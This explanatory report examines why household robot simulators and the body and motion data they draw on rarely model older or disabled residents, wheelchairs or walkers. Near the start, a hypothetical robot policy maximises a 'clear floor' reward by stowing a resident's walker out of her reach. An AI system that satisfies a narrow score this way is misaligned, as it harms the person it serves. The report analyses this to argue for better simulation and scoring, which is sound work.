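# Older and disabled residents and their mobility aids in simulated homes for robots

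## What simulated homes are for, and who will live with home robots

A household simulator is software that models a home, its objects and a robot, so that developers can train or test the robot's control program without a real house. The model home has rooms, furniture, doors that open and things to pick up. The model robot has cameras, wheels or legs, and usually an arm. Some household simulators, such as Habitat 3.0, also include a simulated resident, usually an adult who stands, walks and reaches without difficulty. Wheelchairs, walkers and the people who depend on them rarely appear. Simulated people with impairments do appear in care simulators such as Assistive Gym, a separate kind of software that researchers build for robots that feed, wash or dress someone.

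How much the omission matters depends on how a robot learns from a simulated home, and on who ends up living with it.

### How a robot learns in a simulated home

A robot learning to tidy a hallway, for example, trains in short simulated runs called episodes, each of which starts with some arrangement of shoes, bags and parcels on the floor. At every step, the simulator sends an observation, such as a camera image and the position of the arm, to the robot's control program, called a policy. The policy responds with an action, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The simulator computes the action's effect on the hallway and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Over many thousands of episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode. A test runs the same loop without changing the policy, and the final number is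 used as a score to compare robots.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer simulation to real homes. A computer can run many copies of a simulated hallway at once, often faster than real time. A robot that drives into a simulated mirror does no damage, and every episode can restart from exactly the same state. The simulator also stores every object's position, so a few lines of code can check whether the floor is clear, whereas in a real house someone would have to look.

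A resident who needs a walker to get about might leave it in the hallway while she sits in the living room. A robot clearing the floor might treat the walker as a loose object and wheel it into the cupboard at the far end. The task would count as done because the floor is clear, but the resident could not reach the toilet, the telephone or the front door without her walker.

A simple calculation shows why more training would not fix this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a clear floor, minus a small penalty for time. The robot can clear the floor by parking the walker in the cupboard or beside its owner's chair, but the chair is further away, and the longer trip lowers the reward by an extra amount d. Training therefore favours the cupboard. Now suppose that a share p of the episodes include a resident who needs the walker, and that leaving it out of her reach reduces the reward by c. Always using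 the cupboard then loses p × c on average, so training favours the chair only if p × c is greater than d. If d is 0.1 and one episode in a hundred includes such a resident, c must be greater than 10. If p is zero, the penalty never applies, so its size makes no difference. Including a resident with a walker also changes nothing if c is zero, that is, if the reward takes no account of what she can reach.

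A more capable policy would make the detour only in homes where someone needs it, but it can learn to do this only from episodes set in both kinds of home.

Robots do not learn from simulators alone. An engineer can write a rule about walkers, and a policy may also draw on video of real people. Results from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, give some support to the idea that other data can make up for what a simulator leaves out. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of jobs such as tidying living rooms and making beds, in 30 homes where they had never trained. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour, but with the same task-specific data and other training conditions, completed 9%. Broad data can therefore help robots work in unfamiliar homes, though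 these are the company's own figures. A trial also counted as a success if the robot finished the whole task, which is the same sort of measure as the clear hallway floor. Other data can make up for people missing from the simulator only if it includes those people.

### Who the missing residents are

Older and disabled residents are a large and varied group. Some use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Others use no equipment but are frail, meaning they have so little strength and physical reserve that a small disturbance can cause a fall or an injury. A resident with dementia, a loss of memory and reasoning severe enough to disrupt daily life, may not remember where the robot put something. One with hearing loss may miss a spoken warning, and one with low vision may not see the robot at all. Several of these conditions also make falls more likely.

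*Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* (Olatunji, Shim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that more than 35% of people aged 65 and over in the United States live with a cognitive or physical impairment. Mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that falls short of dementia, affects roughly 12% to 18% of people aged 60 or older. The paper puts the world's population aged 65 and over at 771 million in 2022, almost one person in ten, and cites a World Health Organization projection that one in six people will be 60 or older by 2030. China had 323.38 million people aged 60 and above at the end of 2025, or 23% of its population, and that number may pass 400 million by around 2035, according to Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost childcare, elderly care services with AI, robotics*.

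The 35% figure covers people with either kind of impairment, so it doesn't show how many have both. Olatunji and colleagues write that poor sight, poor hearing and pain often accompany cognitive and mobility impairments and make both harder to live with. Of the twelve people they recruited for their own study, three had both a cognitive and a mobility impairment, four had only a cognitive impairment, and three had only a mobility impairment. The researchers chose participants to fill those groups, so the split doesn't show how common the combination is in the population.

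People with different disabilities may also share a home. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire. Both are 59, so statistics on people over 65 would not include them. Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair, and Brian has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Their robot, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper, reminds him to eat and drink and leads him through exercises. A robot that tidied their hallway would have to leave room for Brenda's wheelchair and could not rely on Brian to remember what it had told him.

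### Are they the market?

Companies and researchers often present ageing and disability as the reason to build home robots. The evidence is mixed on whether older and disabled people are also the main buyers, which would give simulator developers a commercial reason to include them.

The best case for it is Hello Robot, the Californian company that makes the Marquises' robot, Stretch. The company has been piloting Stretch with people who have severe mobility impairments, who steer it from a phone to fetch a drink, close the blinds or feed themselves. One of them, Henry Evans, has quadriplegia and does not speak. He learned to drive the robot with small head movements, and by the end of its stay he was using it to scratch his head and deliver printed poems to his wife, according to the University of Illinois.

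The buyers are mostly researchers and developers rather than older and disabled residents. Disabled World's *Stretch 4* (2026) reprints the launch text, which offers the robot at $29,950 to "researchers, developers, and application engineers". *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people's homes* (2026) reports that the company expected to build only 200 to 300 of them and had already sold the first run. It lists the customers as researchers, enterprises and people developing in-home aides for people with disabilities. Hello Robot has certified the machine only for laboratory and research use, as Fox News' *'CyberGuy': This robo-helper can do chores, shoot hoops* notes. Public research money also supports both of the homes described above. The National Institute on Aging funds the university laboratory that runs the Marquises' robot, and a grant from the National Institutes of Health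 brought Stretch to Evans. So far, most of the money behind the apparent demand comes from research funders.

Labrador Systems began with a case even closer to the hallway example. Its co-founder's mother had started to use a cane and a walker, and kept dropping the dishes. In *Labrador Retriever Robot Helps People Live More Independently*, Dooley explains that she was supporting herself with her arms and had no hands free to carry anything. The company built a robot large enough to carry a laundry basket, which travels between fixed stops that the company sets up for each user, for example "alongside a favorite chair to keep things easily within reach". The designers therefore made reach part of the task, which the hallway score leaves out. Pilots began in early 2021. Dooley describes a man who had lost partial use of his right side after a stroke and a woman with multiple sclerosis, each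 of whom kept the robot for several weeks and praised it. But this is a founder's account of two satisfied users, and it gives no sales figures.

Small user studies suggest the same. Olatunji and colleagues showed Stretch to their twelve participants in a physical mock-up of a home to study what they wanted from the robot, not how well it performed. Participants wanted it to clean and look for safety hazards on its own, but they also wanted to be able to overrule it. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four adults in their 70s and 80s for *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*. These adults struggled with finding things, taking medication and carrying loads, and they often wanted a robot to ask before it moved.

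Sørensen (2025), in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, had nine people aged 27 to 78 try EVE, a wheeled humanoid, in a hospital room laid out as a flat. They valued it for practical jobs but not for personal care. Each asked for a drink of water. Some needed only a glass or bottle on the table, while others needed the robot to put the drink into their hand, in one case holding the bottle still until a partly paralysed hand had closed around it. One participant could not move their arms and needed a glass with a straw on a stand fixed to the wheelchair, so a simulator that scored "water on the table" as success would have counted the task as done when this person still could not drink.

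None of these studies asked anyone to pay. Sørensen also cites earlier work in which older people without impairments saw little use for assistive robots, which suggests that demand is tied more to disability than to age. People with dementia are largely absent even from these studies. Olatunji and colleagues excluded anyone diagnosed with it, and Sørensen excluded people whose cognitive difficulties would make it hard to command the robot.

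National policy also supports the claim, especially in China. VOV's *Trung Quốc đẩy mạnh ứng dụng AI và robot trong chăm sóc* reports that six Chinese agencies published measures on 6 November 2026 to speed up the use of robots and AI in elderly care. A pilot programme in homes, communities and care institutions runs from June 2025 to 2027. An industry estimate in Origo's *Már robotok vigyáznak az idősekre Kínában* (2026) suggests that China's market for service robots in elderly care may pass 10 billion yuan this year. But the equipment in that account includes massage robots, powered leg braces and door sensors that alert community workers when a flat stays shut for more than a day. Much of it is unlike a household robot that tidies a hallway. VOV adds that high costs and products poorly matched to need still hold the sector back. Even an optimistic commentary, Global Times' *Eldercare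 reveals genuine commercial momentum behind China’s robot boom*, says humanoids are unlikely to take on much caregiving soon.

The makers of home humanoids mostly address people other than older or disabled residents. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) launched 1X's humanoid at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised more time for "the things that matter". The robot folds laundry and tidies shelves while its owner relaxes or works nearby. Neither that text nor 1X's product page, *NEO*, mentions older or disabled users. *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, from 1X investor EQT, does mention an ageing population, but as a wider hope, and suggests the robot might later go into care homes. In The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*, the head of home strategy at Dreame, a Chinese maker of robot vacuum cleaners, likewise talks about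 freeing people from drudgery. Tesla has yet to sell its humanoid to anyone and now aims to deliver it to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

Safety may be part of the reason. O'Brien warns that a humanoid that trips can land on someone whose limited mobility keeps them from getting out of the way. Hello Robot makes the same point, though it sells a rival product. 1X tries to reduce the danger by giving its robot a soft body that weighs 66 pounds.

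Helping older and disabled residents is the main stated purpose of some robots and a goal of public policy, but on this evidence, calling these residents the main market is an overstatement. Labs buy Stretch, and 1X markets NEO to people who are short of time. The evidence also doesn't show that able-bodied people have bought most of the humanoids. NEO's advertising shows whom 1X hopes to attract, but the company has published no breakdown of its customers by age or disability.

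The case for simulating these residents does not really depend on who pays for the robot, though. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and set no age or health conditions for anyone in the house. A 45-year-old who wants the laundry folded may live with a parent who uses a walker. Early sales could also affect training. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a 1X employee can guide NEO remotely when it cannot do a job, and each such session improves the underlying model. If few early owners' homes contain a walker, data from real homes will have much the same gap as the simulators.

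### What a simulated resident needs

To catch the mistake in the hallway, a simulator must model the old woman in the chair as well as show her. Six parts of that model help determine whether the robot has left her stranded.

1. Body: her size, shape and posture, and the angles through which her joints can move. These settle whether she can reach the walker's handles from where she sits.
2. Movement: how she stands up, walks and turns, and how long it takes her. A robot that expects a brisk stride will cut across her path.
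3. Equipment: the walker itself, as an object that belongs to her and has to stay near her. For another resident it would be a wheelchair, with its width and turning circle.
4. Balance: whether she can fall. If she sets off without the walker, or the robot brushes against her, the simulation has to be able to show what happens next.
5. Perception: what she can see and hear, and so whether she notices the robot taking the walker away or catches its warning.
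6. Memory: whether she remembers, ten minutes later, that the robot told her where the walker went.

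## How home simulators build a simulated resident

Household simulators mostly model a resident's body and movement. The most detailed simulated residents can sit on a sofa, ride a bicycle or collapse on the floor, but their builders don't describe any who use a wheelchair, walker or cane.

### Which simulators have a resident

In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) called the simulated robots of the time "largely hermits". They built the Habitat 3.0 simulator at Meta to put simulated people in the home with the robot, and compared it with eight other simulators. AI2-THOR, a set of interactive rooms, and ProcTHOR, which generates whole houses automatically, had robots but no people. iGibson 2.0 had people, but they were rigid objects that slid along preset tracks. VirtualHome had animated people who could handle household objects, but no robots.

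Two newer simulators have more active residents. *Virtual Community* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates city districts where people and robots share streets and buildings. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home full of networked devices, where residents cook, sleep and sometimes fall.

| Simulator and version checked | Resident? | Body model | Movements | Seated travel, mobility aid or impairment |
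|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR, as of 2023, from Puig and colleagues | No | None | None | None |
| ProcTHOR, 2022 release, from Puig and colleagues | No | None | None | None |
| iGibson 2.0, 2021 release, from Puig and colleagues | Yes | Hand-designed figures | Sliding along a preset track | None reported |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| VirtualHome, as of 2023, from Puig and colleagues | Yes, but no robot | Hand-designed figures | Reaching, and commands such as "walk" or "pick up" | None reported |
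| RoboCasa | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Habitat 3.0, 2023 paper by Puig and colleagues | Yes | SMPL-X, 12 stored bodies | Walking, turning, reaching, picking up and putting down | None |
| Virtual Community, 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues | Yes | SMPL-X skeleton under a separate skin | Over 2,000 recorded movements, including walking, handling objects and getting into vehicles | Rides bicycles and buses; no mobility aid or impairment described |
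| HomeLoop, 2026 paper by ElMallah and colleagues | Yes | Ten ready-made characters | Standing, desk work, watching television, cooking, sleeping, collapsing | Can collapse; no mobility aid described |

Four of these rows are based on a description by the builders of a different simulator, and the developers of the simulators in those rows may have added people since 2023. That comparison omits BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 household activities, and RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. ElMallah and colleagues describe BEHAVIOR-1K as robots doing household tasks in rendered homes and mention no resident, which suggests but doesn't establish that it has none.

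*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends testing robots in Habitat, AI2-THOR, iGibson and BEHAVIOR-1K before they meet residents or staff. The suggested tests include how quickly a robot recovers after losing track of its position and how much clutter slows it down. Neither test needs a simulated person, so these simulators are reasonable places to run them. One figure caption describes a simulated aged-care apartment where a robot steers around furniture and mobility aids. The caption does not show that any of the listed simulators comes with mobility aids, and the aids it describes are obstacles, much like the furniture.

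### Habitat 3.0, step by step

Puig and colleagues call their simulated person a humanoid. To fetch a mug from the kitchen, the humanoid needs a body, a route, and ways to walk, reach and hold the mug. Different parts of this simulation leave out residents with different disabilities.

The resident's body comes from SMPL-X, a mathematical model that produces a three-dimensional person from 10 numbers for shape and 109 for the pose of the body, hands and face. The builders generated and stored 12 bodies in advance (4 male, 4 female and 4 neutral). Each has a skeleton, which the simulator uses to check for collisions, and a skin, which affects only how the person looks. As the skeleton moves, each point on the skin follows the nearby bones. If v is the point's position on the resting body, w_k is the weight given to bone k, and T_k is that bone's current movement, the point's new position is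 the sum of w_k × T_k(v) over all the bones. The weights never change, so the sum is quick to compute.

A wheelchair user could have any of Habitat 3.0's 12 body shapes, but the shape parameters don't set how far her hips bend, how strong her arms are or whether she can stand. Habitat 3.0 also doesn't provide a wheelchair.

To move a simulated resident to the kitchen, a path planner finds a route around the furniture and marks it with waypoints. A wheelchair takes up more floor than a person on foot, so a planner that allows only for a walking body will route a wheelchair user through gaps that are too narrow. This also affects what the robot learns. If the robot stops in the hallway and leaves a narrow gap, a walking resident gets through and the robot isn't penalized, even though it would have trapped someone in a wheelchair.

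At each waypoint, the humanoid turns on the spot as one rigid body until it faces the next waypoint. It then moves forward while the simulator repeats a motion clip, recorded from a real person, of a single walking cycle (one step with each foot). Puig and colleagues give the humanoid and the robot the same maximum speeds, 2.5 metres per second forwards and 2.5 radians per second when turning. At those speeds, the humanoid would cross a five-metre hallway in two seconds and turn around in about 1.3 seconds. Although these are maximums rather than typical walking speeds, someone moving at half a metre per second would take ten seconds to cross the same hallway.

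A frail resident may take short, uneven steps, lean on the furniture or stop halfway to catch her breath, so slowing down the clip wouldn't be enough to represent her. The humanoid pauses only at waypoints, to turn. A robot that trains by following it gets no practice at waiting behind someone who has stopped for any other reason. A person with a walker also has to alternate between moving the walker and stepping, and the clip doesn't include a walker.

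Once the humanoid reaches the kitchen, it has to pick up the mug. For each stored body, the builders precomputed poses in which one hand reaches different points around the body while the feet stay fixed. The simulator finds the stored poses closest to the one it needs and blends them, moving the hand along a straight line to the mug. The method fails if the mug is too close to the body or too far away.

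Someone in a wheelchair can reach different points than someone standing. Her shoulders are lower, the armrests get in the way, and she may not be able to lean forward without losing her balance. If the simulator used the standing poses for her, it would treat a high shelf as within reach, and a robot could get a full score for putting her mug there.

When the resident's hand reaches the mug, the simulator attaches the mug to it. The mug's weight and the hand's strength make no difference, so a resident with a tremor never spills anything and one with a weak grip never drops the mug. Similarly, in one version of the task, an object jumps to the robot's gripper once the gripper is within 15 centimetres.

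None of these steps involves balance. The humanoid is kinematic, meaning the simulator sets its position directly instead of calculating it from forces, so nothing can push it over. When a robot walks into it, the simulator records a collision and ends the episode.

In one task, Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had to find the humanoid and follow it at a distance of 1 to 2 metres. About half the test episodes ended in a collision between the two: 52% with a hand-written controller and 51% with a learned one. Puig and colleagues can count these collisions, but the simulation cannot show which ones would have knocked a real person down. In their second task, the robot and the humanoid tidy up together. The robot earns 10 points for finishing and 5 for each object it picks up or puts in the right place. If it hits the humanoid, it loses 5 points, whatever kind of resident the humanoid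 represents, and the episode ends, so it can't earn any more.

A developer could set a larger penalty for hitting a frail resident without simulating the fall. The robot would then need a visible sign of who is frail, such as a cane or a slow walk, but the humanoid has neither.

One experiment shows why the collision count matters alongside the success rate. Puig and colleagues removed the small movements, such as backing up and turning, that the robot used to get out of the humanoid's way. With unfamiliar partners, the robot's success rate rose from about 72% to 77% because it no longer spent time making room, but its collision rate rose from 17% to 33%. Although the results varied a lot between partners and training runs, they judged that the higher success rate did not justify the loss of safety.

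### What the stored poses buy

Habitat 3.0 runs at about 1,190 frames a second when it simulates 16 homes at once on a single graphics processor, with a humanoid and a robot in each. With two robots in each home it runs at 1,345, so replacing one robot with a humanoid lowers the frame rate by about 12%. A single home with a humanoid and a robot runs at 136 frames a second. A robot on its own runs at 245, while for a humanoid on its own Puig and colleagues report 188 in the main text and 155 in an appendix.

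The simulator is fast because the slow computations are done before training starts. Generating a body from SMPL-X, or a natural-looking reach from a model of human poses, takes too long to repeat at every step. The simulator stores these results, so during training it only has to look up a pose, blend it with its neighbours and move the skin. This loses some realism. For example, the skin no longer changes shape properly as the joints bend.

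Simulators need this speed because robots take so many steps to learn. The policy for following a person took about 200 million steps to train, or roughly four days on four graphics processors. If each step needs one new frame, a simulator running at 1,190 frames a second would take about 47 hours to produce them all. At 10 frames a second, the figure Puig and colleagues quote for VirtualHome, it would take more than seven months. They warn that such figures come from different hardware and tasks, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is large enough to explain their focus on speed.

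Simulation speed doesn't seem to explain why every humanoid walks the same way. The builders found that removing the skin or the recorded movement made no notable difference to the frame rate. The simulator runs slower with a humanoid than with a robot mainly because the humanoid has more joints. Replaying a recording of a slow, uneven walk should therefore take about as much computation as replaying a brisk one. A set of seated reaches would take time to compute, but only once, before training. A wheelchair would need its own shape and rules of movement, which would probably add more programming time than computing time.

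To show whether a nudge makes a resident fall, the simulator would have to compute the forces on their body from moment to moment, along with their attempts to stay upright. Replaying a recording avoids these calculations. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to leave out falls, but not canes or slow walking.

### The builders' case

Besides the safety and repeatability of any simulation, the builders' main defence is that a first version has to be limited. Puig and colleagues chose two tasks, following a person and tidying up with them, and gave the humanoid the skills those tasks need. They say that its body model, SMPL-X, can take many other movements, either recorded or computer-generated, but acknowledge that their method may not suit more complex actions such as sitting down or opening a cabinet. They leave these for later work.

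The builders have some evidence that a simple humanoid is useful. Thirty people steered the humanoid through the tidying task, either alone or with one of two trained robots. By the builders' measure, efficiency rose to 123% of its solo level with one robot and 134% with the other. The automated tests had ranked the two robots in the same order. This is weak evidence that a simulated person can predict how real people will fare, because the study compared only two robots and the difference between them in the number of steps people took was not statistically significant.

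The participants also made the robots look better than the automated tests had. They finished the task every time, partly because they changed their plans to suit the robot or moved aside to let it pass. Someone who turns slowly or needs a walker can't always do that. Recruiting disabled participants would only partly help, because the figure on the screen would still walk, turn and reach the same way as all the others.

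Habitat 3.0 also gives a good reason to vary the simulated residents. A robot that trained with a single partner succeeded 98.5% of the time with that partner, but only 51% of the time with a mixed group of ten. Robots that trained with three or four kinds of partner succeeded about 72% of the time with the same group. However, the partners differed in which objects they moved, not in how they moved. One stood still and did nothing, which is the closest Habitat 3.0 comes to simulating the woman in her chair. Adding that partner to the training made little difference, perhaps because a person who stays still and needs nothing is easy to work around. Puig and colleagues suggest varying the humanoid's speed as well, but they didn't test whether differences in speed or mobility would cause a similar drop in success.

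Simulating a new kind of resident would also require a new way to score the robot. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) report in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* that the standard tests in Habitat 3.0 and SEAN 2.0, another simulator with people in it, focus on finishing the task, following distance, collisions or personal space. A robot could do well on all of these and still put the walker in the cupboard, and c in the hallway sum would still be zero.

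### What users have added

Later work shows that Habitat 3.0 can take new movements. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added two large collections of recorded motion and a language model that decides what the simulated person does. The person's day runs from 9 am to 9 pm in one-hour blocks. Every hour, the language model picks an aim, such as morning hygiene, and breaks it into tasks, such as brushing teeth at the mirror. It then describes a movement for each task and selects a recording that fits. The humanoid can now sit on a sofa, which it could not do in the original version.

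Ma and colleagues created ten people this way, each with a job, habits and scores for five personality traits, including how outgoing and conscientious they are. In 99.5% of cases, a classifier could tell which simulated person had chosen a given aim. Real participants scored 76% on a multiple-choice test and 71% on a matching test. *PACT* (2026), which studies when a household robot should ask its user a question, also uses ten simulated people with different personality profiles.

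The profiles in *COOPERA* cover jobs, preferences and personality, but not strength or joint movement. If a developer added "uses a walker" to a profile, the language model might plan a quieter day, but the humanoid would still stride to the sofa, because each sequence joins the chosen movement to ordinary walking. Ma and colleagues also used only homes with enough space for the humanoid and the robot to get around. That makes sense for their experiment, but it leaves out cramped homes, where a wheelchair user would have the most trouble.

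In *COOPERA*, both the simulated person and the robot know everything about the home, so neither has to look for anything. The person's memory favours recent and relevant events. It is designed to keep the language model's instructions short, because such models handle long texts poorly, rather than to imitate forgetting.

### Bicycles, buses and a scheduled fall

Virtual Community comes closest to simulating a wheelchair, because its people can travel sitting down. Some are characters from Mixamo, an online library of animated figures, and others are made from computer-generated faces; all use SMPL-X skeletons. As in Habitat 3.0, the simulator repeats a walking clip until the person has gone far enough, and attaches objects directly to the hand. When a person gets on a bicycle, the simulator attaches the person to it and replaces the "walk" and "turn" actions with riding ones. Buses work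 in much the same way, except that the bus follows its own route.

A developer could start building a wheelchair with the same mechanism, by attaching the person to the chair and replacing walking with rolling. Indoor use would be harder to simulate, because the chair would need a width and turning circle, and the person would have to reach things while seated and get in and out of the chair. Someone might also push the chair away while it was empty, as the robot did with the walker. A bicycle at a rental stand doesn't raise these problems, because its rider can walk away without it.

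A language model gives each person in Virtual Community a name, age, job and hobbies, which influence how they spend the day. The description of how the people move does not mention age or health. In one task, a robot follows people home and carries their belongings. Someone with both hands on a walker needs this kind of help, but the simulated people have their hands free. In a commuting test, the planner that ignored buses and bicycles and always walked had the shortest travel times and the fewest late arrivals. It walked an average of 2.44 kilometres a day. Zhou and colleagues record walking distance as a measure of effort, but the test includes no traveller who cannot walk that far.

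These people can't fall either. If one is about to hit something, the simulator stops the movement.

HomeLoop is a partial exception, because its residents can end up on the floor. ElMallah and colleagues included falls because more than one in four people aged 65 and over fall each year. A resident may wear a watch that detects falls, or carry a help button. When the watch raises an alarm, the robot receives only the type of alert, the time and the device that sent it. It then has to find the resident and work out whether she has fallen or is asleep. Two of the 20 tasks depend on that distinction.

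Robots need a test of judgement, and this is a useful one. The best of the six AI models that ElMallah and colleagues tried fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks. Together, the six models failed more than twice as often by doing something prohibited as by not doing something necessary. Calling an ambulance for a resident who is taking a nap harms her, and few other household simulators could measure that harm.

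In HomeLoop, a developer can assign a fall to a resident as an activity, like cooking or watching television. The simulator poses her body on the floor without simulating what made her lose her balance. The robots are kinematic too, and plan a new route when a person blocks their way. HomeLoop can therefore test whether a robot responds well to a fall, but not whether the robot caused it by brushing past her or moving her walker.

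## The body scans and motion recordings behind simulated people

Habitat 3.0 and Virtual Community take a simulated resident's body from a model built on scans of real people, and the resident's walk from a recording of another person. Almost nobody over 65 took part in the scans, and the general-purpose motion collections include no one documented as an older adult. This is one reason simulated residents stand upright and walk with long strides.

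### From scans to ten numbers

SMPL-X, the body model in both simulators, is a formula. Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Body Capture*, designed it to recover a person's body, hands and face from a single photograph. Without the terms for facial expression, it reads:

M(θ, β) = W(T̄ + B_S(β) + B_P(θ), J(β), θ)

β stands for the ten shape numbers, θ for the joint angles, and M for the finished body. The calculation starts with T̄, a template of 10,475 points on the skin. The shape term, B_S(β), then adds β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β₁₀S₁₀. Each S lists a displacement for every point, and the matching β scales those displacements. If all ten numbers are zero, the template keeps its shape.

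The S lists come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which a set of bodies differ. S₁ describes the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the scanned people, S₂ describes the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Osman, Bolkart and Black found in *STAR* (2020) that the second number in a related model closely follows body mass index.

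The rest of the formula puts the body into a posture. J(β) locates the joints based on the body's shape, since a tall person's knees are higher than a short person's. B_P(θ) makes small corrections for how flesh changes shape as joints bend. W then applies the angles in θ and moves the skin with the bones, as in Habitat 3.0.

### Who stood in the scanner

Pavlakos and colleagues learned the shape patterns from 3,800 scans of people standing with their arms held away from their sides. The scans came from CAESAR, a survey that the US Air Force ran with a Dutch research organisation and a group of companies to help design products such as cars, aircraft and clothing. The survey measured 4,431 volunteers, with 2,375 in North America, 1,255 in the Netherlands and 801 in Italy (Robinette, Blackwell and colleagues, 2002, *Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR) Final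 Report*). All but one of the North American sites were in the United States. The planners chose the Netherlands because it had the tallest population in NATO, and Italy because it had one of the shortest.

They divided the volunteers by sex, ethnic group and age band (18–29, 30–44 and 45–65), with no category for disability or for people over 65. The summary tables list only five people over 65, all in North America.

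The planners calculated how many people each group needed using the formula n = (1.96 × s / c)², where s is the spread of heights within a group and c is the accuracy they wanted for its average height. With a spread of 70 millimetres and an accuracy of 10 millimetres, n is 188. They therefore based the sample size on how accurately it would estimate average height. This is reasonable for designing a car seat, but it is little help in deciding how many people with curved spines a survey should include.

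The standing scan would also have excluded anyone who could not stand unaided. Volunteers put their feet on printed outlines, and staff told them to "stand up straight and look straight ahead". CAESAR also scanned its volunteers in two sitting postures, but SMPL-X learned its body shapes from the standing scans.

Osman and colleagues also criticised CAESAR, whose volunteers matched the US population of 1990. They found that a model trained on its scans missed some of the body shapes in SizeUSA, a more recent survey of about 10,000 people. Adding the SizeUSA scans to the training data made their own model fit bodies it had not been trained on better.

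DINED, a Dutch database of body measurements, includes a national study of older people by Delft University of Technology. The study took about 80 measurements from each of 750 people aged 50 and over, with a separate group for those over 80. They all lived independently, so the study leaves out care-home residents, and 80 measurements give far less detail than a full scan. A developer could still use them to check whether a simulated older body has believable proportions.

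### What the shape numbers leave out

Changing β can make a resident taller, heavier or broader in the hips, but it cannot give her a pronounced stoop, because every body it produces is the template plus a mixture of differences among people who were standing as straight as they could. A few volunteers may have had curved spines, but the ten patterns capture only the largest differences across the whole sample, so they leave out a rare one like this.

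A developer could instead use θ to bend the model's spine, which has joints. But θ describes only one moment. When the simulator plays a walking clip, the clip supplies new angles for the whole body, so the stoop disappears unless the developer adds it back to every frame.

Contractures, which are permanent losses of joint movement, raise a similar problem. For example, a person may no longer be able to straighten a knee past a 30-degree bend. The pose parameters θ can set the knee at 30 degrees, but nothing in the formula stops the next frame from straightening it. A programmer could forbid smaller angles with one line of code, but the walking clip would still place the hips at the height of someone with straight legs. The foot would then hang above the floor unless the clip was changed too. RCareWorld, a care simulator, bases its avatars on clinical data instead.

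A missing limb is even harder to represent, because the template always has two arms and two legs, and β only moves existing points. *AJAHR* (2025) solves this for SMPL, the model that SMPL-X extends, by using special values in the pose input to collapse all the points of the missing part into one place near the joint where the limb ends. The method uses synthetic amputees to train software that reconstructs a person's body from a photograph. *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that works from a written description of the limb difference, but only for arms and hands. Both methods change the body's surface. Animating a resident would also require data on [how to reach and carry with one arm], which neither method supplies.

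### A body model with an age setting

Brégier, Fiche and colleagues (2025) built Anny, the body model in *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body*, without scans. They used 1,136 body variations that artists drew for MakeHuman, a free program for designing human characters. Anny's settings, such as age, height, weight and muscle, each run from 0 to 1. An age of one third gives a child, two thirds gives a young adult, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. Values above two thirds move towards old age, and the researchers say the model runs "from infants to elders".

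The evidence is better for Anny's child bodies than for its older ones. Brégier and colleagues matched the children's heights and body mass to World Health Organization growth standards. They also fitted the model to three scans of children, with an average error of 2.0 millimetres against 3.2 for SMPL-X. Anny offers an older body, which SMPL-X does not, but they report no such check for old people. Their test on 400 adult scans gave an average error of 2.5 millimetres, slightly worse than the 1.9 they got from SMPL-X with 300 shape numbers, and they don't break the results down by age. They also warn that Anny's settings reflect the artists' stereotypes.

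The age setting changes only the shape of the body. To make training pictures, the team gave each figure a random pose from AMASS, a large archive of motion recordings. An 80-year-old figure could therefore have any posture in the archive, including a young athlete's.

### Who walked for the cameras

In *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets*, Yu, Wang and Zheng (2025) set out to count the older people in motion recordings. They searched an index of academic papers for work from 2021 to 2025 on human movement and datasets. They kept public datasets of everyday locomotion recorded with optical markers, which cameras track as a person moves. Where a dataset combined several others, they went back to the originals. This left 41 datasets with more than 995 participants. Clinical researchers made 19 of the datasets, and the other 22 were general-purpose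 collections of the kind that animators and simulator developers use.

Yu and colleagues identified 121 older adults, about 12% of the total, all in eight of the clinical datasets. Many of those recordings cover only the legs, or the legs and trunk, which is not enough to animate a whole person. They report full-body recordings for 75 older adults, but the entries in their table add up to 68, and 22 of those 68 people were recorded only standing still.

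Half of the general-purpose collections have no older adults, and the other half give too little information about age to tell. A few older people may be among the 109 participants in Carnegie Mellon University's collection (CMU), for example, but a developer who wanted an older person's walk couldn't identify one.

Even the clinical recordings show older adults doing little besides walking and standing. Two of the clinical datasets show people getting up from a chair, which is when the woman in the living room would reach for her walker, but neither includes older participants.

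### Young actors playing old

Four of the general-purpose collections contain "old" walks, about 12 minutes in total, which performers acted out. To see how realistic these walks are, Yu and colleagues compared each one with normal walking from the same collection and checked whether the differences matched those that clinicians find between older and younger adults. They had to leave out many of the usual measures, partly because some collections represent the foot as a single point, which makes it hard to tell when the heel lands.

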